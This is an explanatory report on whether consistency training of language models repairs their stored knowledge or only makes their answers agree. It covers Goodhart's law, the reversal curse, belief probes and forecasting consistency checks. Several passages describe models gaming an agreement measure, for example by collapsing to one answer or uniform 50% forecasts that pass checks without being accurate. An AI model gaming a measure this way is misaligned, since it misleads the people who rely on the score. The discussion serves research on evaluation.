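# When consistency training changes a language model's answers but not its knowledge

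## What consistency and belief mean for a language model

A language model is a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text; with further training it can hold conversations and answer questions. Language models often contradict themselves. For example, a model may name one city as a country's capital, then name a different city when the question is reworded. In research on these models, consistency means agreement between answers to questions related by meaning or logic, whether or not the answers are true. Consistency training is any further training that rewards a model for agreeing with itself, usually without giving it the correct answers. It can substantially increase agreement, but it is much less clear whether it corrects the knowledge behind the contradictions or only makes the outputs agree in the ways it rewarded, partly because it is hard to settle what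 it would mean for a model to know or believe something.

Training has two stages. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes the first, pretraining. The model receives the opening of a passage, such as "New Orleans is in", and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark). The training program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, so that the token that came next in the passage would get a higher probability another time. After several passes over much of the good-quality text on the internet, the model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. The parameters store the fact as a tendency to continue certain texts in certain ways, not as an entry that reads "New Orleans: Louisiana". *Measuring and Improving Consistency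 in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) points out that pretraining does not explicitly train the model to give the same answer when the wording changes.

Fine-tuning is the second stage of training. It adjusts the model in the same way as the first stage, but with a smaller set of chosen material or towards a chosen reward. To make a chatbot, for example, developers have the model write several answers to one prompt, collect people's ratings and train it towards the higher-rated answers. Consistency training rewards agreement among the model's answers, or uses agreement to choose the training material. This could change the facts stored in the model, or only its habits of answering.

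### Accuracy and consistency

The sitcom *Seinfeld* first ran on the network NBC. Suppose a model has to complete two sentences, "Seinfeld premiered on ..." and "Seinfeld originally aired on ...". The model is consistent if it gives the same answer both times, whether that answer is NBC, which is right, or ABC, which is wrong. If it answers NBC once and ABC once, it is inconsistent, and a reader who does not know the answer learns only that at least one of the two is false.

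Elazar and colleagues measure accuracy, the share of answers that are true, separately from consistency because a model can be consistent without being accurate. They include a baseline that ignores the subject of the question and always gives the most common answer for the factual relation. A factual relation is a property linking a subject and an object, such as "originally aired on" or "capital of". The baseline scores 100% on consistency and 23.1% on accuracy. Collapse is agreement that a model reaches by giving the same answer regardless of the question.

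Real models can have steady average accuracy even when rewording a question changes whether they answer it correctly. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded questions from four benchmarks on facts and mathematics, checked that the meaning was unchanged, and tested 13 models with random variation in the output switched off. Average accuracy typically changed by no more than five percentage points. Yet for up to 23% of questions, the grade on the original wording differed from the majority grade across all the wordings, and up to 47% of the sets of wordings contained conflicting results. Average accuracy changed little because some answers went from right to wrong while others went from wrong to right.

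The latest of those models are GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 32B, which newer ones have overtaken. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that five more recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, kept the same moral verdict on nine or ten out of ten pairs of paraphrases. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because ten pairs leave a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points either way, and a model has far fewer ways to contradict itself when choosing between two verdicts than when answering an open question.

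### Four relation types

Paraphrase is one of several ways two answers can be related. The relation type is the kind of relation being tested, and four types matter in the rest of this report.

For paraphrases, such as the two *Seinfeld* sentences, the answers should be the same. Generator–validator agreement holds when a model is asked to check its own answer and accepts it. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from September 2023, when ChatGPT answered "what is 7+8?" with 15 and then answered "False" to "7+8=15, True or False". A validator that approves everything would get a perfect score, because it agrees with every generator. In some of their tasks, Li and colleagues prevent this by randomly asking the generator for either a correct answer or a deliberately incorrect one. The validator then has to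 accept the correct answers and reject the incorrect ones.

A consistent model gives opposite answers to a question and its negation. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*, a survey by Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), cites a failure by the model Llama 2 70B, which answered "true" both to "Is an albatross an organism?" and to "Is an albatross not an organism?". Implication constrains answers in one direction only. Given that birds have wings, a model that answers "yes" to "Is a magpie a bird?" must also answer "yes" to "Does a magpie have wings?" to be consistent. Cheng and colleagues report that a question-answering model named Macaw accepted that magpies are birds and that birds have wings, but denied that magpies have wings. A model that said magpies have wings but are not birds would not contradict itself, since many winged things are not birds.

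### Counting agreement in pairs

Elazar and colleagues compare every phrasing of a fact with every other one. Consistency is the percentage of these pairs in which the two answers match. A fact with n phrasings has n(n−1)/2 pairs, so four phrasings give 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 pairs. The table shows an example with four phrasings of the *Seinfeld* question ("premiered on", "originally aired on", "was first shown on", "made its debut on").

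| Answers to the four phrasings | Share correct | Matching pairs | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC, NBC, NBC, NBC | 100% | 6 of 6 | 100% |
| ABC, ABC, ABC, ABC | 0% | 6 of 6 | 100% |
| NBC, NBC, NBC, ABC | 75% | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| NBC, NBC, ABC, ABC | 50% | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| NBC, ABC, CBS, Fox | 25% | 0 of 6 | 0% |

One stray answer lowers the score more in a small set than in a large one. Among n phrasings it breaks n−1 pairs, or 2/n of the total. That is half the score with four phrasings but only a tenth with twenty, the most that Elazar and colleagues collected for any one factual relation. Scores from sets of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable. Scores from different studies aren't either, because studies can define agreement differently. Faghih and colleagues count a whole set as conflicting if any two results in it differ, so the last three rows of the table would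 all count as conflicting. For factual questions they also compare grades (correct, incorrect, not attempted) rather than answers, so ABC and CBS, both wrong, would count as agreement.

### Why anyone would train on agreement

All the consistency figures in the table can be calculated without knowing that the right answer is NBC. This is useful because correct answers, or labels, cost money to collect, and for some questions nobody can supply them. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) made an early and clear case for using consistency on questions nobody can answer. Its example is a model that forecast a 50% chance of Argentina winning the 2026 football World Cup. Before the tournament nobody could say whether 50% was a good forecast. But the same model had to give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because a team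 cannot win without surviving it. A lower figure would prove that at least one of the two forecasts was wrong, though not which. More generally, if people can verify that the inputs stand in some relation P, and P guarantees that the true answers stand in a relation Q, then the model's outputs must stand in Q as well.

Fluri and colleagues proposed consistency checks for evaluating models, noting that a violation proves an error but that a model can pass every check and still be wrong. They also ran one experiment on making models more consistent, using instructions in the prompt as a simple substitute for training. They told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each forecasting question and answer the two together. Strong violations of the negation check (a gap of more than 0.2 in probability) fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong violations on paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, about five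 more questions out of 104. GPT-3.5-turbo also got better on negation and worse on paraphrase, but unlike GPT-4 it improved on a third check, which tests whether conditional probabilities are consistent with each other. These numbers are small, and prompting doesn't change a model's parameters, so the experiment is weak evidence of what training would do. It is still a reason to test for transfer, meaning improvement on relation types, factual relations, tasks or facts outside the training, instead of assuming it.

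Later work used agreement itself as the training signal. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) have a pretrained model label a set of examples, such as proposed solutions to mathematics problems, as true or false, and then fine-tune it on those labels. A search procedure picks the labels that maximise α·P − I, where P measures how confidently the model predicts each label from all the others, I counts logical contradictions, and α sets the balance between them. P alone would reward giving every example the same label, because each label would then be easy to predict from the others. The penalty for contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same problem as true, is meant to prevent this.

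The method matched fine-tuning on true labels for mathematical correctness and common misconceptions. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) calls this surprising for an unsupervised method, and places it within scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise models that could game whatever signal people give them. Wen and colleagues also tested the method on guessing an author's gender from blog posts. It reached 80% accuracy, while five human annotators produced labels that were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate. When the researchers invented a private preference for poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than chance. Agreement helped draw out concepts the model had already learned in pretraining, but could not supply a missing one. Consistent labels can also be wrong, as many of the human annotators' were, and optimising hard for consistency runs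 into Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measured once it becomes a target.

### Two accounts of belief

Saying that training changed a model's answers but not its beliefs requires some idea of how a belief would differ from an answer. There are two main candidates.

On the behavioural account, a belief is a stable pattern in what a system does. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, take this account from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we may as well speak of a raccoon's beliefs if doing so lets us predict what it will do. Belief in this sense comes in degrees. Hase and colleagues test for it by changing one of a model's answers and checking which others change. If the model's answer to "A viper is a vertebrate" changes, its answer to "Vipers are vertebrates" should change too, as should any answer that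 follows logically, such as whether a viper has a brain. Its answers to "A viper is venomous" and "Chile is a country" should stay the same. The small models they tested, of about 100 million parameters, scored under 70% on paraphrase consistency, and Hase and colleagues concluded that these models had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent.

Current models do far better on a stricter version of the test. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models cases with an unknown yes-or-no fact, such as whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, and used 16 different prompts for each case. Some asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet at stated odds. They then inferred a single number per case from some of the responses, treated it as the model's degree of belief, and tested whether it could predict the other responses. For the most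 capable models, it ranked those responses correctly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models did much worse. The experiment tests whether a model's responses are consistent with each other, so the inferred number may still be wrong about the patient. It also covers only decisions about a single unknown, which is quite different from testing knowledge of encyclopaedic facts.

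The rival account looks inside. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in a language model. Economists find out what people believe by paying them on bets, and a model can neither receive the money nor, as far as anyone knows, want it. Researchers can, however, read every number in the model's computation, which nobody can do with a person. So they look for an internal representation of truth: some state by which the model marks a sentence as true or false and which then helps to determine its output. The usual instrument is a probe, a small classifier trained on those internal states. For a representation to count as belief-like they set four conditions, each a matter of degree:

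- **accuracy**: it is mostly right where the model ought to know the answer;
- **coherence**: it respects logic and does not shift with rewording;
- **uniformity**: it works the same way across subjects;
- **use**: the model draws on it in producing text.

They argue that coherence alone is too weak because properties other than truth are also coherent. For example, "most Westerners believe this" can be about as coherent as "this is true".

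The doubt about models' behaviour dates from 2024. Smolin and Wilder found that capable models' hypothetical bets fit their stated probabilities fairly well, which weakens the doubt for those models but does not settle it. They also leave open whether belief requires a particular internal state.

The same model can also count as believing a claim on one account but not on the other. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They measured what they call belief depth, which covers whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, whether it keeps to the fact when challenged, and how closely the fact resembles ordinarily learned facts in the model's internal states. When the researchers planted the facts through a persuasive prompt, the model used them in related tasks but often dropped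 them in argument, and its internal states for them still differed from those for genuine knowledge. Fine-tuning on tens of thousands of synthetic documents produced deeper belief for most facts. Even then, a model fine-tuned to hold that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text.

This report's working definition draws on both accounts: a model's underlying belief is what it treats as true across different forms of question and uses in further tasks, rather than what it outputs for one prompt. Internal measurements count as evidence about this belief, and behaviour on forms of question not used in training counts for more than behaviour on the trained forms.

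Suppose the model that gave NBC three times and ABC once is trained on paraphrase agreement and now gives NBC all four times. On the behavioural account, its belief has changed if the change extends to forms it was not trained on, so that it accepts "Seinfeld premiered on NBC", rejects the negation and names the right network when it writes a history of American sitcoms, while its answers about other shows stay the same. On the internal account, the state that marks the sentence as true must have shifted, and the new answers must depend on that state. If the state already favoured NBC before training, then the training changed an answer and there was no belief to correct. Whether an unchanged internal state counts as a failure therefore depends on what it encoded before training.

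## How training on agreement can leave knowledge unchanged

The main reason to doubt that consistency training repairs knowledge is Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart stated in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. It holds that any regularity seen in statistics will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Models that know more tend to contradict themselves less, and developers put pressure on this regularity when they train for consistency.

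*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four variants. In each, someone has a goal and uses a measure of it to guide decisions.

- In regressional Goodhart, choosing the cases with the highest scores also means choosing cases that chance errors pushed up, so the goal falls short of what the scores suggest.
- In extremal Goodhart, the measure reaches values so unusual that its old relation to the goal no longer holds.
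- In causal Goodhart, the person steering raises the measure by a route that does not act on the goal.
- In adversarial Goodhart, somebody else with different aims exploits the measure.

The variants often occur together. The causal one matters most here, because it explains how a measure can improve while the thing it used to indicate stays the same.

### Observing consistency and intervening on it

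Garrabrant's earlier essay *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) illustrates causal Goodhart with a person who wants to be taller, notices that good basketball players are tall, and takes up basketball. Height helps people play well, so skill is a sign of height, but practice improves skill without making anyone taller. Garrabrant wrote that he could not think of a good example from AI, but consistency training may be one.

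A model's knowledge of a fact is well organised if many different questions lead to the same stored fact. The model then gives the same true answer each time, so it is both accurate and consistent. Accuracy and consistency therefore tend to go together, even if neither causes the other. Consistency training rewards agreement between answers. If organising knowledge better is the easiest way to increase agreement, accuracy will rise too, but there may be easier ways that leave the knowledge unchanged.

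Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places where someone can intervene. A teacher who coaches general exam skills acts on a shared cause of the scores in two different tests. Both scores may rise, but each becomes a less reliable guide to the other. A teacher who alters the grades changes only the measure, which they call metric manipulation. The third place is an intermediate link between the goal and the measure. In a language model, the shared cause is well-organised knowledge, the measure is agreement between outputs, and the intermediate link is whatever turns stored knowledge into an answer to a particular form of question. Fine-tuning could change any of the three, and we can't tell which from a higher consistency score alone.

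A buyer who compares twenty models and picks the most consistent will probably get one that knows more than average, because knowledge is a common reason for consistency. If a developer instead trains a mediocre model until it is just as consistent, its score has a different cause, and the buyer's inference no longer works. In the notation of causal statistics, P(knowledge | consistency = 95%) can differ from P(knowledge | do(consistency = 95%)), where "do" means that somebody set the value rather than just observing it. Garrabrant calls this problem causal Goodhart and points out that it disappears when people only choose among existing options by their scores. A developer who intends to raise consistency in order to increase knowledge should first check that one causes the other.

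Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured consistency and also intervened to change it. They asked eight language models, with various prompts, for the probabilities of events in 2024, and used ten logical checks to measure how badly the forecasts contradicted each other. They compared these results with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Forecasters that contradicted themselves more also had larger errors, with an overall correlation between 0.49 and 0.85 depending on the question set and the measure of contradiction. The correlation varied a lot between checks. One check on conditional probabilities reached 0.92, while the negation check had a negative correlation on one of the two question sets. Paleka and colleagues attribute part of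 the correlation to better models being both more consistent and more accurate.

Paleka and colleagues put GPT-4o mini inside a procedure that asks for forecasts on related questions and replaces them with mutually consistent ones. For example, forecasts of 50% and 60% for two wordings of one question both become about 55%. This reduced contradictions on the checks the procedure used, but it did not reliably reduce contradictions on other checks or make the forecasts more accurate. The experiment was preliminary, used one small model and changed the outputs without any training, so it supports the causal argument but does not show what fine-tuning does. Paleka and colleagues also warn that a model trained on their measure could learn to game it. A model that forecasts 50% for everything passes the paraphrase and negation checks. It would fail the conditional check, because its forecast that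 P and Q both happen would have to be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A check that is harder to pass with trivial forecasts should be a better training target, though nobody has shown that it is enough.

A more recent experiment did involve training. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to revise groups of related forecasts from GPT-5.1, using the reasoning behind each forecast. Their training objective gave nearly equal weight to three things: accuracy on events with known outcomes, consistency, and closeness to the original forecasts. The Brier score improved by 9.3%, and contradictions fell by more than 80%. When they dropped consistency from the objective, the Brier score improved by 9.7%, not significantly different from the first result, and contradictions still fell by 52% on one measure and 37% on another.

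Training on true outcomes made the forecasts more consistent, but adding a reward for consistency did not make them more accurate. This is what we would expect if knowledge produces consistency and not the other way round. The evidence is incomplete, however, because none of the trained variants used the consistency reward without the true outcomes.

### Ten questions in two forms

A small invented example shows what can happen when agreement is the only reward. A model answers ten questions, each in form A and in form B. It gets six right in form A. In form B it gets four right, all of them among those six. On one other question it gives the same wrong answer in both forms, so its answers agree on 4 + 1 = 5 questions.

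Training then raises agreement to 10 out of 10. The table shows four of the ways in which this can happen.

| | Right in A | Right in B | Mean accuracy | Agreement | Agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6 | 4 | 50% | 5 of 10 | 80% |
| The model learns the facts | 10 | 10 | 100% | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| B copies A | 6 | 6 | 60% | 10 of 10 | 60% |
| A copies B | 4 | 4 | 40% | 10 of 10 | 40% |
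| One fixed answer to everything | about 1 | about 1 | about 10% | 10 of 10 | about 10% |

An agreement loss, the quantity that such training tries to minimise, is the same for all four outcomes. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the general form as

L = E[d(f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂))]

Here x is a question, τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of asking it, f is the model's output or internal state, d is the distance between the two results, and E is the average over questions and ways of asking. The formula does not include the correct answer. If d is 0 when two answers match and 1 when they differ, the loss in the example is 0.5 before training and 0 after it, whether the model has learned everything or collapsed into a single answer. The outcome depends on factors such as where the model starts, which changes are easiest to make, and what else the training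 rewards. Researchers have seen collapse in practice.

When B copies A, mean accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, although the model has learned no new fact and gives true answers to the same six questions as before. A report that "consistency training improved accuracy by ten points" would be correct but could easily mislead. If A copies B instead, mean accuracy falls by ten points and agreement is the same.

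The model could also copy its form A answer on some questions and its form B answer on others. It would then get between four and six questions right, because it had answered four correctly in both forms and six correctly in at least one. In general, if a model is right on *a* questions in form A, *b* in form B and *c* in both, choosing only between its existing answers leaves it with at least *c* and at most *a* + *b* − *c* right. This maximum can be higher than the number right in either form. If the model had been right in both forms on two questions instead of four, perfect choosing would have given 6 + 4 − 2 = 8 right answers, all of which it had already given in one form or the other.

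The last column of the table is a small example of Goodhart's law. Before training, agreement was a useful sign of correctness, since 80% of the agreed answers were right, compared with half of all answers. If B copies A, the forms agree on every question and 60% of the agreed answers are right. On the five questions where they used to disagree, both forms are now right on two and wrong on three, and there is no longer any disagreement to flag those three errors.

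Many methods of consistency training begin by keeping only the answers on which two forms agree. Li and colleagues reason that answers accepted by both generator and validator are more likely to be correct. This holds in the example, where four of the five agreed answers are right. Causal Goodhart does not apply to this step, which only selects among existing answers, but it can apply to fine-tuning on them, which is an intervention. The model already gives these five answers in both forms, so any gain on the other five questions depends on how the training generalises. The training also reinforces the one wrong answer among the five.

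A forecaster can resolve a contradiction between two forecasts by compromising between them as well as by copying one. Yuan and colleagues imagine a forecaster that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The second event implies the first, so it cannot be more likely. The smallest change that removes the contradiction sets both forecasts to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the change makes the first forecast less accurate, although it was exactly right before.

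Even then, the total squared error falls from 0.04 to 0.025. For constraints of this kind, moving to the nearest consistent forecasts cannot increase the total squared distance from the true probabilities, because those are themselves consistent. Arithmetic alone can therefore improve accuracy, without any new information about the election. Other ways of removing contradictions can increase the error. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, the smallest-change method and asking GPT-5.1 to reconcile the forecasts both removed every contradiction, but the first improved the Brier score by 2.8% and the second made it 4.0% worse.

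Applying a consistency loss to a model's internal states does not remove the ambiguity. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) describes a probe trained without labels on pairs of statements, one answering a question "yes" and the other "no". If the probe gives the "yes" statement probability p⁺ of being true and the "no" statement probability p⁻, the consistency loss is [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]². A probe that always outputs 0.5 would have zero loss, so the method adds a penalty for low confidence.

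*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that the combined loss still does not single out truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a city, a probe can output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question has the property, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 when it does not. This probe is perfectly consistent and confident, but its outputs do not indicate which answer is true. In practice, a probe may still find knowledge if knowledge is the most prominent feature in the internal states, but a low loss does not prove that it has.

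### Knowledge or access

A defender of consistency training can accept this arithmetic and still argue that the training improves the model's access to what it knows. The model answers two of the questions correctly in form A and wrongly in form B, so it has the information. If form B merely failed to elicit that information, bringing the form B answers into line with form A fixes the problem, and someone who asks in form B now gets two more true answers. The defender can add that it is unreasonable to demand more, because training without correct answers brings in no outside facts. It can only make better use of what the model has stored or can infer. Even for the model to "learn" all ten facts, the missing four would have to be recoverable from what it already has.

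There is good evidence that models store facts they often fail to produce. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model usually (in more than half of gradable responses) supplies it in at least one of two tasks that include the original passage leading up to it. They count it as known if the model usually answers all four questions about it correctly, two phrased differently to ask for the object given the subject and two phrased differently to ask for the subject given the object.

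The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but could not recall roughly a quarter to a third of them when they had to answer immediately. When such models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40 to 65% of the encoded facts they could not recall directly, compared with 5 to 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Since the reasoning used no outside source, much of the missing knowledge must already have been in the models.

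This supports the access reading for some relation types more than others. Failures were concentrated on rare facts and on reversed questions. Phrasing had no significant effect in any of 104 statistical comparisons, so the result gives less support to paraphrase training in particular. But those comparisons were of overall performance and could miss changes in individual answers that cancel out, as Faghih and colleagues found.

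A model may also store a fact more than once, whereas the word "access" implies a single copy that several questions can reach. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) examined "knowledge neurons", the units that a localisation method identifies as storing a fact. Across several models and methods, it often found different neurons for different wordings of a question about the same fact. The methods are imperfect, but if the finding is right, training form B to match form A might store a second copy of the fact instead of connecting B to the first.

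The defence also applies only when the better answer replaces the worse one, which the agreement loss does not ensure. When A copies B, the same training removes the model's access to two facts it could previously express.

### Five tests

Researchers can withhold correct answers from training and still use them for testing. Five measurements would help them tell whether training corrected the model's knowledge or only made its answers agree.

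1. Accuracy in the stronger form. If training only copied form A into form B, accuracy in A stays at six. A rise above six in the example would mean that the model had found a right answer it gave in neither form. Where the two forms overlap less, the figure to beat is a + b − c, since a model can exceed its stronger form by borrowing from the weaker one.

2. Untrained relation types. A model trained on paraphrases should also do better on negation, implication or checking its own answers if the training reached the underlying belief. No improvement there counts against a broad repair, but would still be compatible with a narrow one that opened up form B alone.

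3. Held-out facts. If form B was a faulty route to stored knowledge, repairing it with some facts should make form B more accurate on others. If the model only memorised matching answers, the old gap between A and B should remain. Agreement alone is not enough for this test, because a collapsed model agrees with itself on held-out facts too.

4. Further tasks. A model that can now use a fact should draw on it when solving a problem or writing a longer text, without a question that resembles the training examples. Failure is harder to interpret than success, since the task may be difficult for other reasons.

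5. Internal measures. A probe that already favoured the right answer before training, together with evidence that form B's output now depends on that state, would point to repaired access. A shift in the state from the wrong answer to the right one would point to a changed belief. If neither happens and only the outputs change, alignment of outputs is the likelier explanation, provided that the probe reads truth and not some other consistent feature.

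## Why a model can know a fact in one form and miss it in another

Consistency training is meant to remove contradictions that arise in ordinary training. Much of the evidence on how they arise comes from experiments in which researchers teach a model invented facts in one form and test it in another. Invented facts cannot have appeared in the pretraining data, so the researchers know exactly which forms the model was trained on.

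### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on one-sentence facts about fictitious people, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a film called "A Journey Through Time". Each fact came in 30 paraphrases that kept the name and the description in the same order. For facts with the name first, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right description 50.0% of the time when asked about the name, but never gave the right name when asked about the description. It gave the right name no higher probability than a random name. For facts with the description first, it scored 96.7% in the trained order and 0.1% in the reverse order.

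Berglund and colleagues tried larger models, another model family, extra facts shown in both orders, and training text in the form of questions and answers, but none of these helped the model answer questions that reversed the order of a fact. With thirty wordings of each fact, the model could answer new questions that kept the original order but almost none that reversed it. This gives reason to doubt that paraphrase training would help with other relation types.

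Real facts show a similar gap. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. This evidence is less direct, because the researchers did not know what text GPT-4 was trained on, and its developers may have trained it not to discuss private individuals. But Llama models without such training had the same weakness, and Calderon and colleagues found it in newer models too. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that even the whole internet is not enough text to prevent the problem, because most facts appear rarely. A rare fact may well appear in only one order.

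The cause is next-token training. Training on a sentence of the form "A is B" adjusts the parameters to make B more probable after A, but this adjustment does not make A more probable after B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model, in which one block of parameters links A to B and another links B to A. Training on facts in the "A is B" form updates the first block and leaves the second at zero.

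Some reversals should fail because the reversed statement doesn't follow from the original. "Barrington is a director" does not imply that any given director is Barrington, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that simply swapping A and B can test whether a model makes a mistake rather than a valid inference. The reversal curse concerns cases where the reversed statement does follow.

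Researchers can get a model to answer reversed questions, which give the second part of a fact (B) and ask for the first (A), by changing its training. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) hid words in the training sentences and had the model fill them in, so that it sometimes had to supply A from B. They showed it many facts in both orders, then tested it on others it had seen only with A first. On fictional celebrities, BERT, a small model that reads text in both directions, answered 86.4% of the reversed questions correctly, and Gemma 3 4B answered 45.0%. Models trained the ordinary way scored near zero. When the researchers never hid A, accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where they tried this.

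Coda-Forno and colleagues then looked at the internal states of Gemma and BERT and found that the state for a fact was far from the state for its reverse. A probe also could not tell whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to some other fact (unrelated in Gemma, about the same subject in BERT). They conclude that both models probably stored the two directions as separate entries. The probe could detect only linear patterns, so a more complicated link may exist. Still, the result supports the suspicion that training can store a second copy of a fact instead of improving access to the first.

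### The same facts in the prompt and in the parameters

A model that fails to reverse a fact it learned in training can usually reverse the same fact when it appears in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two conditions in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the documents in its prompt (only an eighth of them for the largest sets), then checked which of several candidate answers the model gave the highest probability.

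When the prompt contained the facts about Berglund and colleagues' celebrities, the model reversed them almost perfectly. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was near zero, which is worse than guessing among the four candidate names, one of which was always right. The fine-tuned model always picked names that had appeared as completions during training, whatever the question. Fine-tuning had therefore given the model a habit of answering that interfered with reversing the facts.

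The advantage of the prompt was smaller for 100 comparisons between invented things. For example, the model had to decide from "femp are more dangerous than glon" whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. The nonsense words may be part of the reason, because the model also did much worse in context when the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested syllogisms. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model should infer that all troff are yomp. After fine-tuning on 69 such examples, the model scored somewhat above chance, perhaps because word association happens to give the right answer for some kinds of syllogism. It did much better with the examples in the prompt.

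Their last main test used 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals. The researchers suggest that other facts helped indirectly. For example, a model trained on "birds include eagles" may reach "eagles are a type of bird" partly because it has also read that eagles have wings. The reversal curse is thus less absolute for facts connected to other facts the model has learned than for isolated ones. Putting the articles in the prompt still worked better overall, though it hardly helped with categories about which the articles stated only one fact.

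The researchers then used the model's ability to reason from a prompt to improve its training data. They had a model write rephrasings and reversals of each sentence, and inferences linking each document to the others, and added all of this to the fine-tuning set. Accuracy on the celebrity reversals rose to about the level of the prompt condition, and accuracy on the articles was often higher than in the prompt condition. Accuracy improved even on rephrased questions about facts in the original training set. The added sentences contained only information that the original documents already supported.

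This supports the view that much of the inconsistency is a problem of access. Gemini could reverse a fact, but fine-tuning had not stored the fact in a form the model could retrieve when asked the reversed question. However, the main experiments used only one model. On some tests, including syllogisms, a smaller version of it did worse with the documents in the prompt than after fine-tuning. A model that reasons poorly from a prompt has less to gain from training on its own inferences.

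### Statements and questions

Besides word order, the format of a prompt can affect whether a model recalls a fact. Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, trained Llama 3.2 3B on biographies of 10,000 invented people, each giving six facts in a fixed order from birth date to blood type. The model then recalled 98.7% of the facts when continuing a biography, but only 0.2% when asked a direct question.

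Next they trained it on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on the other half. It answered 35.9% of the questions correctly. When they mixed the biographies and the question–answer pairs in a single stage of training, the model answered 74.7% correctly. Forgetting does not explain the difference, because both models still recalled at least 97% of the facts in the biographies.

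Consistency training needs to pass this kind of test on held-out facts. Practice in answering questions about 5,000 people helped the model answer questions about others from stored facts, but it helped much less when the practice came after the model had stored those facts. In the model trained in two stages, accuracy was 78.9% for the birth date, which came first in each biography, and 19.1% for the job, which came fourth. Probes showed that the internal state leading to the job at the end of a long passage differed from the state for a short question. The difference mostly disappeared for a single sentence about the job. The failure therefore seems to come more from the long text before the fact than from the question format.

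Consistency training normally follows pretraining, so it resembles the less successful of these two procedures. The comparison is loose because Zhang and colleagues supplied correct answers. Their paper has also not been peer reviewed.

### Recognising an answer before producing it

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied how generator–validator disagreement changes during training. They tracked two abilities through three phases of training: producing a fact (generation) and judging a proposed answer (verification). They invented 150 facts, 25 in each of six categories such as politics and medicine, and wrote 10 paraphrases of each, for a total of 1,500 sentences. One fact was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They fine-tuned models from four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2) at two sizes each, from 3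 to 14 billion parameters.

Training used only the statements. In testing, the models had to name the cure, accept Hoibalbali as a proposed answer, and reject a wrong one. The verification score gives equal weight to accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, so a model that accepts everything gets 50%.

In the first phase, all eight models learned to verify the facts before they could generate them. For a while, a model could score well above 50% on verification and close to zero on generation. The gap usually closed with more training, but it never closed for the smaller Phi-4 model. The training loss fell steadily throughout, so it could not be used to tell when the gap opened or closed.

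In the second phase, the researchers trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. The models' ability to generate the original facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off higher, especially in the larger models. A fact that a model can no longer produce may therefore still be stored in its parameters.

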